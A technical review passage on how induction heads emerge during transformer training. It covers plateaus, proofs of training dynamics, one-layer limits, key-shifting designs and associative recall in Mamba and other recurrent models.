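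The two-layer attention-only models passed through three stages. They began by giving every token the same probability, then plateaued for a long time at roughly unigram predictions, and then switched rapidly to bigram predictions. Their output moved away from the unigram predictions during the switch, so the plateau was a distinct strategy and not just slow progress. One-layer models never made the switch. Models with three heads per layer, trained on chains in which each token depends on the previous two, passed through four stages, with a separate plateau for each simpler method.

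The finished head attends to every token that followed an earlier A and averages them. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove that a two-layer circuit can also do something in between the two methods. For chains like these, and without a start marker, its prediction for B is

$$\frac{e^{\beta} \times (\text{B after A}) + (\text{B after anything else})}{e^{\beta} \times (\text{all tokens after A}) + (\text{all other tokens})},$$

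where each bracket is a count and $\beta$ is the strength of the match. In the example, this is $(4e^{\beta} + 3)/(5e^{\beta} + 15)$. It equals 0.35 for $\beta = 0$, 0.63 for $\beta = 2$ and 0.79 for $\beta = 5$, and approaches 0.8 as $\beta$ grows.

Once the first layer supplies the previous token, changing one number can move the circuit gradually from unigram to bigram prediction. The finished circuit therefore allows a gradual change, so the reason for the jump must be in training. D'Angelo and colleagues also found the predicted attention patterns in trained models, including standard transformers. With longer contexts, partial matches also count, which may be related to the multi-token matching in Redwood's models. A start marker adds a constant to the counts, like the extra 1 and 3 above.

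Edelman and colleagues then changed the data so that counting single tokens did not help. The models learned faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. The easy solution of counting tokens therefore seems to slow learning in this task.

Edelman and colleagues' analysis of a simplified model without softmax suggests why. After one training step, the second layer has begun to match equal tokens, but the first layer mostly favours the current token over the previous one, which is the unigram arrangement. The first layer favours the previous token most strongly only after the second step. They prove that two steps can reach the bigram solution if the second uses specially chosen, harder examples. They do not prove that ordinary training has a long plateau, and when they trained the simplified model, it spent little or no time on unigram predictions.

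The theory predicts that, on the way to the solution, the first layer will also start to favour tokens three, five or seven places back, although only the previous token is useful. Edelman and colleagues saw this in real transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss.

The disagreement with Reddy probably arises because the partial solutions in the two tasks train different things. In his task, guessing among the context's labels trains a classifier that the full circuit will need. In the Markov task, counting single tokens pushes the first layer toward attending to the wrong positions. In ordinary text, some simple strategies could therefore help induction heads form while others delay them.

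### Nineteen dimensions and a quadratic wait

Muşat and colleagues, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, give the most detailed account of how the weights change. In their task, the input lists $N$ items with labels and then repeats one of the items. They first trained a standard two-layer attention-only transformer and found that its weights had a very regular structure. For the theory, they used a modified version that keeps each layer's output in separate coordinates instead of adding it to the residual stream, merges the query and key matrices, and has no value matrices.

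This model has $28D^2$ weights if each item is a vector of $D$ numbers, or 114,688 weights for $D = 64$. Muşat and colleagues prove that only 19 independent numbers change during training, whatever the size of $D$ or $N$. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and the data have no preferred direction.

The argument relies mostly on the last assumption. Rotating every item vector in the same way leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the average gradient must also stay the same. Only multiples of the identity matrix stay the same under every rotation, so each block of weights that compares items with items can only grow or shrink as a whole and can be described by one number. Similar arguments for labels and positions leave three numbers in the first layer, twelve in the second and four in the output.

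The proof does not determine which of the 19 will grow. In the experiments, three did:

- the first-layer number that makes each label attend to its item;
- the second-layer number that makes the final item attend to the label with a matching item;
- the output number that turns the retrieved label into the answer.

Together, these three form an induction head, and they correspond to Reddy's $p$, $m$ and $c$. When Muşat and colleagues froze the other 16 at zero, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner.

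A second theorem covers only these three numbers, under the stricter assumptions that all the vectors are at right angles to each other, training is continuous, and the final item always repeats the last item in the list. A number counts as emerged when it passes one half. The output number always emerges first, after a time proportional to $N$ when $N$ is large. The matching number comes next and the previous-token number last, both after times proportional to $N^2$.

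This happens because attention is spread evenly before training, so the second layer retrieves an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up roughly $1/N$ of that average, which is enough for the output number to start growing. The matching number depends on two such averages, one in each layer, so its gradient is roughly $1/N^2$. Once the matching number has grown, the first layer gets a strong signal and learns quickly.

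Suppose that with 32 pairs the output number emerges after 100 units of time and the complete head after 5,000. With 64 pairs, the theorem predicts about 200 and 20,000, so the wait between them grows from 4,900 to about 19,800. Each sequence is also about twice as long (129 tokens instead of 65), so with the same learning rate and number of sequences per step, the model processes about eight times as many tokens before the head appears.

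Doubling a language model's context window would not necessarily delay its induction heads fourfold. Text models learn from a prediction at every position, and repeated names often appear close together. Muşat and colleagues suggest that such clustering shortens the effective context, but they leave this for future work.

### Other proofs about training

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Implement Induction Heads*, prove a different rate. Their model has to produce two outputs, one that repeats the token two places before the current one and one that an induction head would give. It learns the fixed-distance rule first, while its performance on the induction part hardly improves. The plateau lasts for a time proportional to

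$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\, L\, \ln(1/\sigma)}{w^2},$$

where $L$ is the sequence length, $\sigma$ is the initial size of the weights, $\alpha$ is the relative weight of the fixed-distance rule, and $w$ sets how selective the target's attention is. Doubling the length doubles the plateau here, instead of quadrupling it. Starting from weights of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 also doubles it.

During the plateau, the matching weight grows exponentially, so it takes as long to go from 0.001 to 0.01 as from 0.01 to 0.1, but the earlier growth barely changes the loss. The positional weight doesn't have this slow start, so the model learns the fixed-distance rule much faster.

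The linear and quadratic results are compatible because the training procedures differ. Wang, E and colleagues train the first layer to completion before they start training the second. The second layer then receives a clear copy of each previous token, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' model that signal is initially diluted by a factor of about $N$. This dilution probably accounts for the extra factor.

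*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to Markov chains where each token depends on several earlier ones, and to a model with a feed-forward layer. It proves that training converges in three phases. The feed-forward layer first learns which earlier positions matter, then each first-layer head settles on one of those positions, and finally the second attention layer learns to compare the results. For chains where each token depends on a single earlier one, training produces an ordinary induction head. Like Wang, E and colleagues, Chen, Sheen and colleagues analyse the layers in stages, so their proof is poor evidence for the order in which the layers would learn if trained together.

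### Softmax and linear attention

This leaves open whether the softmax in attention makes the change more abrupt. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the attention scores directly. The paper studies a one-layer model that has to output the previous token at every position. What it calls a "copy head" is a previous-token head, not the copying step of the induction head.

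Their theory is Bayesian. For a given number of training sequences, it works out which attention pattern is most probable once both the data and a preference for small weights are taken into account. They reduce the possible patterns to a mixture of two, one that attends equally to all positions and one that attends only to the previous token. As the amount of data increases, the best mixture changes:

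| | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Few sequences | attends equally to all positions | makes no use of the context |
| First change | first-order transition, straight to the previous token | second-order transition, to equal attention |
| Next change | none | gradual crossover to the previous token |

In a first-order transition, the best pattern jumps from one competing solution to another when the second becomes better than the first. In a second-order transition, the best pattern changes continuously, starting at a definite point. In a crossover, it changes smoothly without a definite starting point.

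With 25 tokens per sequence and a vocabulary of five, the softmax model changes abruptly at about 300 training sequences. For linear attention, the predicted transition is at about 23 sequences and the predicted crossover is at around 322. For both types, networks trained in the usual way with the Adam optimiser had attention patterns close to those predicted.

This theory describes a jump as the amount of training data increases, with training run until it settles at each amount. Olsson and colleagues observed their phase change over time in a single run. The two are related, since a language model that never repeats its text sees more data as it trains, but a jump in one setting does not prove a jump in the other. The theory also assumes a very wide model, random tokens and a direct training signal for copying the previous token, which language models do not have.

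Lavie and colleagues point out that formulas like the $N^2$ one can't be used to distinguish a true transition from a smooth crossover, because either could take a time proportional to $N^2$. They are right that this limits what Muşat and colleagues proved, but they mistakenly describe the model as a linear transformer. It uses softmax in both attention layers.

### Both heads at the same moment

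In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) designed a task to make the circuit form as reliably as possible. The tokens are random vectors, so there is no vocabulary to memorise. The last vector in each sequence is correlated with one earlier vector, at a random position, and the model has to output a version of the vector that follows this earlier one. Only the correlation distinguishes the matching vector from the others.

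The transformers showed a plateau, a drop and a second plateau. Both head scores stayed near chance on the first plateau and rose together to nearly 1 during the drop. Previous-token heads always appeared in an earlier layer than induction heads. The researchers repeated this with the standard Llama 3 and GPT-2 architectures, using 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Some settings changed how sharp the drop was and some runs failed, but every model that solved the task had high scores for both heads.

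The circuit was also reusable. Gonon and colleagues froze the internal layers of a trained model, replaced its input and output layers, and trained only those on handwritten characters. The modified model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a new model needed. They also found that recurrent and state-space models did much worse on the original task, which is relevant to comparing architectures on recall.

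Gonon and colleagues' theorem covers much less than their experiments. It assumes a perfect previous-token head and fixed copying, with only the matching weights trained. If training succeeds and meets some further conditions, these weights keep growing in a direction that separates the correct position from the others as widely as possible. Attention becomes ever more selective, but slowly, because the size of the weights grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 1,000 steps to a million only about doubles their size. The theorem describes what happens after the model has found the solution, and Gonon and colleagues leave the sharp drop as an open question.

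### Circuit, data or attention function?

The studies disagree about which part of the circuit comes first.

| Study | Order | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | output, matching, previous token | proof and experiments in a simplified model |
| Reddy | classifier, then both attention layers almost together | experiments and a three-number model |
| Edelman and colleagues | matching, then previous token | calculation for a simplified model; less clear in transformers |
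| Chen and colleagues | previous tokens, then matching | proof with training in stages |
| Gonon and colleagues | both heads together | experiments with standard transformers |

In the text-trained Timaeus model, by contrast, the scores of the previous-token heads rose before those of the induction heads. This is probably because knowing the previous token helps complete common phrases in ordinary text, even without an induction head. In most of the synthetic tasks, it has no use until the rest of the circuit works. The synthetic results are therefore a poor guide to the order in which these heads develop in a language model.

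These results are better evidence about the cause of the jump. The long plateau comes mainly from the circuit having several parts that are of little use on their own. The clamping experiments support this most directly, because the plateau shrank or vanished when Singh and colleagues supplied the missing parts. The proofs establish the same kind of dependence between parts in simplified models.

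The data determine how long the plateau lasts and whether the model gets past it. Longer lists, more labels and the availability of a simpler method can all extend it. In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, removing the simpler method eliminated most of the plateau without any change to the architecture, so abruptness cannot be a fixed property of the circuit.

Lavie and colleagues provide narrower evidence that softmax matters. They show that it makes the previous-token half jump where linear attention changes gradually, but only as the amount of data varies. They conclude that a softmax model shows no sign of the jump beforehand. Reddy's model did show signs during training, since it gradually got better at guessing among the labels in the context, although its attention to the correct label rose only at the jump itself. Lavie and colleagues suggest studying a two-layer model with causal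 masking next, which could show whether the previous-token half still jumps when its only use is as input to an induction head.

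## Can one layer be enough?

In the original experiments, only models with two or more layers formed induction heads. This is partly because a standard head in the first layer, however wide, cannot detect which token came before B.

But a one-layer transformer might still predict B without any head attending specifically to B. It could gather information about the whole text and compute the answer after the attention layer. Ruling this out requires a separate argument that depends on the size of the model.

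### A lower bound on size

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, study a strict version of the task. At every position, the model has to output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a special symbol if there is no earlier copy. Suppose a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision. If it solves the task for all sequences of $n$ tokens, even with only three different tokens, then

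$$h\,m\,p \;\ge\; c\,n$$

for some fixed constant $c > 0$. Two layers can manage with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and about $\log n$ bits of precision. Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the size that one layer needs, but adds only a constant number of bits for two layers.

The proof uses a two-player game. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which one, and she can send only one message. She has to send at least $k$ bits, because otherwise two different strings would share the same message, and Bob would get a wrong answer for one of them at any position where they differ.

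A small one-layer transformer that solved the induction task would let Alice send less. The players build a sequence in which her bits take up every second place. Bob puts a 0 in front of each bit, except for the one he wants, where he puts a question mark. The sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is

$$0\;\;1\;\;?\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

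Induction at the last question mark gives 0, which is the bit Bob wants.

At this last position, each head outputs a weighted average, which splits into two parts:

$$Y = \frac{N_{\text{Alice}} + N_{\text{Bob}}}{Z_{\text{Alice}} + Z_{\text{Bob}}} .$$

Here $N$ is a sum of weighted value vectors and $Z$ is the sum of the weights. The query comes from the final question mark, which both players know. Each key and value depends only on its own token and position, so Alice can compute her part without knowing Bob's choice. For each head, she sends the average of her value vectors ($m$ numbers) and the logarithm of her total weight (one number), using $O(p)$ bits per number. Bob adds his own part, runs the rest of the model and reads off the answer. The message has $hmp$ bits, up to a constant factor. It must have at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, which gives the theorem.

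Bob computes everything after the attention layer, so even a huge feed-forward layer there would not help. Position encodings don't help either, because the proof lets keys depend on their positions in any way.

The theorem still allows a one-layer model to solve the task without an induction head. If $m$ is at least $n$, a head can attend equally to every position and write each token into its own coordinate. Its output then contains the entire text, and a sufficiently complicated function after the attention layer can look up the answer.

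The bound is also fairly weak for models of ordinary size. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads and 768 dimensions. With 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is 147,456, whereas Alice's string in a text of 8,192 tokens has only about 4,096 bits. So the theorem does not rule out a model of this size solving the three-token task. The simpler argument about single heads explains why these models had no induction heads, but the evidence that they learned no good substitute comes only from the experiments.

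*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers are enough, even with one head in each and no feed-forward layers. In that construction, the first layer uses only relative positions and the second uses only the content of the tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result to Markov chains of any order, so matching on several preceding tokens does not require a third layer. In the basic circuit, the first layer's function is simple enough that a component that needs much less compute might replace it.

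### Mixing each key with the one before it

The proof also suggests that making the key at each of Alice's bits depend on the token before it would help. Alice could then no longer compute her part alone, because that token belongs to Bob.

Olsson and colleagues had already tried this in 2022. In their "smeared key" models, each head has one extra learned number, $\alpha$, and replaces its keys with

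$$\hat{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1} .$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the share of the current token's key between 0 and 1. The first key in the text stays the same.

In the earlier example, *lamp, frog, salt, lamp*, suppose the query for *lamp* scores 10 against the key for *lamp* and 0 against all others. The table shows the scores from the second *lamp* for three values of $\sigma(\alpha)$.

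| Position | Token | Token before it | Share 1 (standard) | Share 0.5 | Share 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | lamp | start marker | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | frog | lamp | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | salt | frog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | lamp | salt | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| | | **Attention to frog** | almost 0 | 0.33 | 0.999 |

With a share of 0.1, the head attends almost entirely to *frog*. The values are not smeared, so the head reads *frog* there and raises the logit for *frog*. In the two-layer circuit, a previous-token head has to copy *lamp* to that position first, but here the key already contains *lamp*. Each key has to be mixed with the previous token's key rather than the next one's, because a position has no access to later tokens.

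One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues expected that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement would come early and the rest at the usual time. They considered the results consistent with induction heads being the main cause. Their text also mentions an earlier change in models with more than two layers, but the details list only one- and two-layer smeared-key models.

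This experiment helps address the main alternative explanation for the phase change, which is that models then learn to combine heads across layers in general. A one-layer model has no earlier layer, so its improvement cannot come from combining heads across layers. The experiment is still an imperfect test of induction, because a smeared key also lets a head attend to particular pairs of tokens it has memorised.

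Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, mix each token's key with the previous token's key, and do the same for the values with separately learned weights. They prove that a single head in one layer can then compute an idealised induction rule exactly, by taking its keys entirely from the previous token and its values entirely from the current one. The two-layer construction they compare it with is only approximate and uses vectors twice as wide, since each position has to hold two tokens.

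Another experiment used random sequences with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. The standard one-layer transformer struggled to learn the task. One layer with shifted keys and values learned it as well as two standard layers and much faster, with half the parameters. Giving the standard model four layers did not speed it up. Shifting the keys and values made no difference to how well models memorised fixed three-token phrases, so it does not seem to be a general improvement in learning.

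Part of the speed may come from some heads starting with favorable values by chance. The current token's shares of the key and the value start at random values between 0 and 1, so about one head in 25 starts with at least 80% of its key from the previous token and at least 80% of its value from the current one.

Xu and colleagues point out that a one-layer model trained only on sequences of the form A B A can succeed by always copying the previous token, and it will then fail on A B C A. The distance between the two copies of A therefore has to vary across the training sequences.

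### Short convolutions and token shift

A smeared key is a very small case of a short convolution. A typical one replaces each vector $x_t$ with a weighted sum over four positions, the current one and the three before it:

$$\hat{x}_t = \sum_{s=0}^{3} w_s \odot x_{t-s} .$$

The $\odot$ means that each dimension has its own weights. If $x$ is the key, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are zero, and all dimensions share the same $w_0$ and $w_1 = 1 - w_0$, the convolution gives exactly the smeared key. With separate weights, a convolution can also shift some dimensions and leave others unchanged. The keys can then read the shifted dimensions and the values can read the rest, much as the two-layer circuit keeps the previous and current tokens in separate subspaces.

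Many architectures already include something like this. The state-space model Mamba and two related recurrent designs, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, apply a short convolution after their input projections. Primer, a variant of the transformer, applies one to its queries, keys and values. The recurrent model RWKV uses a "token shift", which mixes each position's input with the previous position's.

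Canon layers, which Allen-Zhu (2025) introduced in *Physics of Language Models*, add short convolutions at up to four places in each layer of a transformer or recurrent model. A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), explains them with the same A B ... A example, in which the convolution copies A to the position of B so that attention does not have to. In eight matched pairs of transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, the version with Canon layers always had the higher average score on standard benchmarks. The convolutions add at most about 0.15% more parameters. The Canon versions also apply rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the convolutions may not account for all of the gain.

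In smaller synthetic experiments, Allen-Zhu found that most of the benefit of Canon layers for multi-step reasoning came from later layers. Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small fraction of it, so the gain does not come mainly from replacing a previous-token head near the start of the network.

Two very large open models from 2026, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin 535B-A23B, also convolve their keys. Researchers could find no previous-token heads in such models and wrongly conclude that the models have no induction circuit.

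In all these designs, the model still has to find the match and retrieve B after the shift. An attention head can compare its query with every earlier key, but Mamba has to keep the pairs in a state of fixed size. Changing the convolution length in small Mamba models can show how much their recall depends on it.

### Two one-layer designs from 2026

Two papers from the chip company Qualcomm build the shift into attention by using differences between neighbouring tokens. Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, changes the keys to

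$$\hat{k}_j = k_j + \gamma\,(k_j - k_{j-1}) = (1+\gamma)\,k_j - \gamma\,k_{j-1}$$

and the queries in the same way, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The minus sign is not a problem, because the head can learn to give equal tokens a negative score. Suppose that score is −10, $\gamma$ is 1, and only the keys change. In the *lamp* example, *frog* then scores 10 and both *lamps* score −20. The even mix of keys in the table above left these three positions tied.

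Maitra presents a theorem that one such layer can perform induction, but the proof is only an argument about one term of the attention score. That term is large when the token before the current one matches the token before the attended one. In X A B ... X A, it favours the earlier A, and copying from there would predict A again. The term that finds B compares the current query with the previous key. This term is also in the full expression, so the design can work even though the proof is based on the wrong term.

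The training results are more convincing. On associative recall, where the model gets a list of key-value pairs and has to output the value for one key, a one-layer model with $\gamma = 4$ reached 83.4% accuracy. The same model without the change reached 1.2%, which is about chance.

Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) prove in *Phase Space Attention* that shifting the queries alone is not enough. In a simple random model of the task with $T$ positions, a head with ordinary keys gives its highest attention to the right position with probability at most $1/(T-2)$, regardless of its width or precision. This makes the earlier argument about single heads precise. As they acknowledge, their result is weaker than the theorem of Sanford and colleagues, and their design does not contradict that theorem because the theorem assumes that each key depends only on its own token and position.

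They then trained several versions on a task with 14 pairs, using three random seeds for each. Chance accuracy was 0.071.

| Layers | What the model mixes with the previous token | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0.033 |
| 1 | queries, by difference | 0.033 |
| 1 | keys, by difference | 0.949 |
| 1 | queries and keys equally, by difference | 0.811 |
| 1 | smoothing filter instead of a difference | 0.428 |
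| 1 | queries and keys, in learned proportions | 1.000 |
| 2 | nothing | 0.036 |

The version that learned its own proportions ended up using almost pure differences for the keys and leaving the queries almost unchanged. The *lamp* example suggests why changing both is worse. If the query at the second *lamp* also subtracts the query for *salt*, then *salt* gets the same score as *frog*, and the head has to rely on something else to tell them apart.

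The two-layer standard transformer in the last row of the table failed, and did no better with three times as many training steps, even though this architecture is capable of induction. The one-layer standard model's failure in the same setup is therefore not evidence that one layer is incapable. The experiment does show that a single layer with shifted keys can learn the task, and that under these settings this solution is much easier to learn than the two-layer circuit.

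The benefit also depends on the task. When Maitra, Sood and colleagues varied the distance at random in another small induction experiment, the best strength was zero at every depth they tested. In models with 91 million parameters, a strength of 0.8 reduced the average time to learn induction from 2,700 steps to 717, but these models have twelve layers. Maitra and colleagues also use a simplified model of attention scores to derive a formula for the strength at which induction should appear. They do not claim the formula as a theorem about trained transformers.

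### What counts as one layer

A single layer can also perform induction if its heads run one after the other. Heads in the same layer normally run in parallel, so none can read another's output. If the second head can read the first one's output, the usual circuit fits into what someone might still call one layer. But this model performs two attention steps in sequence, as a two-layer model does, so it is not a counterexample to the original claim.

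The pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2 doesn't need a previous-token head. It still needs two attention layers and a one-token shift, but the shift is in the query.

The original claim that a single layer cannot form an induction head therefore holds for standard transformers, although a large enough layer might solve the task in some other way. More generally, an induction head needs the one-token shift, which a second attention layer can provide. Smeared keys or a short convolution can also provide it, so one attention layer can be enough in models that have either.

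## Small state-space and recurrent models on recall tasks

Mamba gets its one-token shift from a short convolution at the start of each layer. But it has no attention, so it cannot access earlier tokens directly. Any information it will need later must fit in a fixed-size state, regardless of the text's length. Researchers have used small models and artificial sequences to test whether such a model can perform the same function as an induction head, and how.

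### A state of fixed size

A state-space model reads a text one token at a time and carries the past forward in a list of numbers called the state:

$$h_t = \bar{A}\,h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at position $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. $\bar{A}$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, $\bar{B}$ sets what the new token adds, and $C$ sets what the layer reads out. The layer runs this recurrence separately for each input dimension, storing $N$ numbers per dimension. A Mamba layer first expands its input from $D$ to $2D$ dimensions, so its state has $2DN$ numbers. For $D = 1{,}024$ and $N = 16$, that is 32,768 numbers regardless of the text's length. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text.

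In earlier state-space models such as S4, the matrices are the same at every position. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made them depend on the current token, which they call selection. In the simplest case the update becomes

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t ,$$

where the model computes $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the token. If $g_t$ is near 0, the token leaves the state alone, and if it is near 1, the token replaces what was there. Gu and Dao tried this on a task where the model has to reproduce 16 tokens scattered at random among filler. Selection raised the accuracy of a plain S4 model from 18.3% to 97.0%.

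The size of a recurrent model's state limits how many tokens it can store, however selective the model is. A random token from a vocabulary of $V$ carries $\log_2 V$ bits, so storing $n$ of them takes $n \log_2 V$ bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes about 15.6 bits, so a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers (32,000 bits) can hold at most about 2,050 random tokens.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this count into a theorem about copying. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on the state. If the state can take $|S|$ different values, the model can give at most $|S|$ different answers, but there are $V^n$ equally likely strings. The probability of a perfect copy is therefore at most

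$$\frac{|S|}{V^n} .$$

A model whose state is one bit too small succeeds at most half the time, and one whose state is ten bits too small succeeds at most once in 1,024 attempts. This limit applies to every model with a fixed-size state, including older recurrent networks such as the LSTM. Extra parameters do not help unless they enlarge the state, because the weights are the same for every text.

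So exact copying must fail at some length. But the theorem concerns random strings that the model has to reproduce in full. Real text is easier to compress, and induction often needs only a small part of it. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a model with enough memory will learn to use it.

### One token or a whole string

Gu and Dao tested two-layer models on what they call the induction heads task, which requires completing a pair seen earlier in the sequence. The vocabulary had 16 tokens. They trained the models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 1,048,576. The table gives the accuracy in per cent at some of these lengths; guessing would score about 6. H3 and Hyena are earlier alternatives to attention whose mixing of positions does not adapt to the text in the way Mamba's does, and xPos is a position encoding designed for long texts.

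| Model | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, absolute positions | 100 | 58.6 | 26.6 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| Attention, xPos | 100 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| H3 | 100 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Hyena | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Mamba | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mamba did this with about 74,000 parameters, roughly half as many as the attention models, but the task requires very little memory. Even a model that kept the latest successor of all 16 tokens would need only $16 \times 4 = 64$ bits at any sequence length. Gu and Dao attribute the result to Mamba's ability to remember the relevant token and ignore everything in between. The attention models had plenty of memory at 1,024 tokens, and their scores at that length depended heavily on the position encoding, so they probably failed because they had never seen those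 positions in training.

Transformers did better than recurrent models at copying whole strings, the opposite of the previous ranking. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters, and a 40-million-parameter LSTM, the largest they could get to train, on random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. The LSTM learned to copy shorter strings but never those of 300 letters. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, and one with a specially designed position encoding was nearly perfect on strings of up to 1,000 letters.

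Lack of memory cannot explain this. A string of 300 letters contains $300 \times \log_2 26 = 1{,}410$ bits, and a single Mamba layer of width 1,024 could hold more than 20 such strings if each number in its state stored one bit.

Copying letters is also harder than the basic A B ... A pattern. Each letter appears 11 or 12 times on average in a 300-letter string, so a match on one letter leaves many candidates. The transformer with the special encoding seemed to match on about five letters, since its accuracy started to fall when Jelassi and colleagues repeated a sequence of five or more letters within the string. By their bound, the probability that a random 300-letter string contains a repeated five-letter sequence is below $300^2/26^5$, or 0.8%, so five letters are nearly always enough.

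In another experiment, the model received a string and a short key taken from it, and had to produce the tokens that followed the key. If the key comes after the string, the model has to store the whole string, because the key could come from anywhere in it. If the key comes first, the model only has to store the key and find its match. After training on strings of at most 30 tokens, the recurrent models did poorly on longer strings when the key came last. When it came first, they were perfect on longer strings and beat some of the transformers. Both versions require the model to find a match and continue from it, so the recurrent models' trouble must lie mainly in storing the string.

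### When training is the problem

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, suspected that many reported failures came from poor training settings. In over 3,000 runs, they used a version of associative recall with several queries per sequence, a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and up to 64 key-value pairs. Attention worked over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates and nearly perfectly within a narrow window that an earlier study's coarser search could miss. With the finer search, Mamba solved the task on long sequences where it had previously seemed to fail.

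The shape of the model mattered as well. On the copying task of Jelassi and colleagues, they got these results:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

If $N$ is the same throughout, the wide Mamba has almost a third less total state than the 24-layer one, but it copies perfectly. Comparisons that match parameter counts by adding layers therefore put Mamba at a disadvantage. Some other architectures still scored poorly after tuning. In a comparison of position encodings, Mamba scored 99%, Hyena about 30%, H3 about 24%, and the recurrent model RWKV about 19%.

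Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, changed only the weights that training starts from. The recurrence multiplies each token's contribution by $\bar{A}$ at every later step. If $\bar{A}$ is 0.9, only 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps, and a model that starts like this gets hardly any training signal about distant tokens. Trockman and colleagues set $\bar{A}$ close to 1, so nothing fades at the start. Leaving out a scaling factor that they also set to about 1, the layer then computes

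$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} (C_i \cdot B_j)\, x_j ,$$

where $C_i$ and $B_j$ come from the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$. This is linear attention (attention without the softmax), with $C_i$ as the query and $B_j$ as the key. They also made the weights that produce $C$ and $B$ similar to each other, so that related tokens match from the beginning.

A four-layer Mamba with this initialisation learned within a few hundred steps to copy strings twice as long as those in training, with reasonable accuracy. Mamba-2, a later version, did about as well with a state size of 32 as it had with 512 under the default initialisation. The longest strings the model could learn to copy rose from under 1,000 tokens to around 4,000, and the limit on associative recall rose from about 900 to at least 1,800. It still could not handle strings much longer than its training examples. Since the change added no memory,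 most of the default models' memory had been going unused.

Training can also fail on tasks that require much less memory. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, gave two-layer models four key-value pairs, then distracting tokens, then one query. Three kinds of recurrent model scored at chance even on the shortest sequences, while a two-layer attention model scored 100%. Without the distractors, some of the same recurrent designs could recall 32 pairs.

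Boesch and Wee then trained an unchanged recurrent model on short gaps between the pairs and the query, and gradually lengthened the gaps. Its accuracy went from 2% to 100%. This worked for seven of ten random seeds, compared with one of ten when they only scored more answers per sequence. For sequences of 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the gap was lengthened on a fixed schedule, but all six succeeded when it was lengthened only while the model's accuracy held up. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence about what an architecture can do.

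### A loss bump without a solution

Okpekpe and Orvieto also followed one-layer models through training, on sequences of 256 tokens with 16 pairs. Hyena's loss fell smoothly as its accuracy rose. The attention model's loss stayed fairly flat, dropped suddenly and then flattened again, but its accuracy barely changed, even at a width of 2,048. Mamba's loss also dropped suddenly, and the model solved the task at a width of only 64.

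They report that one-layer attention recalls about one pair per sequence on average, whatever the number of pairs. They suggest that training was pushing the attention model toward induction heads, which it could not use in a single layer. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to guess among the values in the context, which gives the same score. Guessing this way would lower the loss from about $\ln 8{,}192 = 9.0$ nats to $\ln 16 = 2.8$, with almost no effect on accuracy. Singh and colleagues and Reddy saw the same partial solution in their two-layer models, before any induction head had formed.

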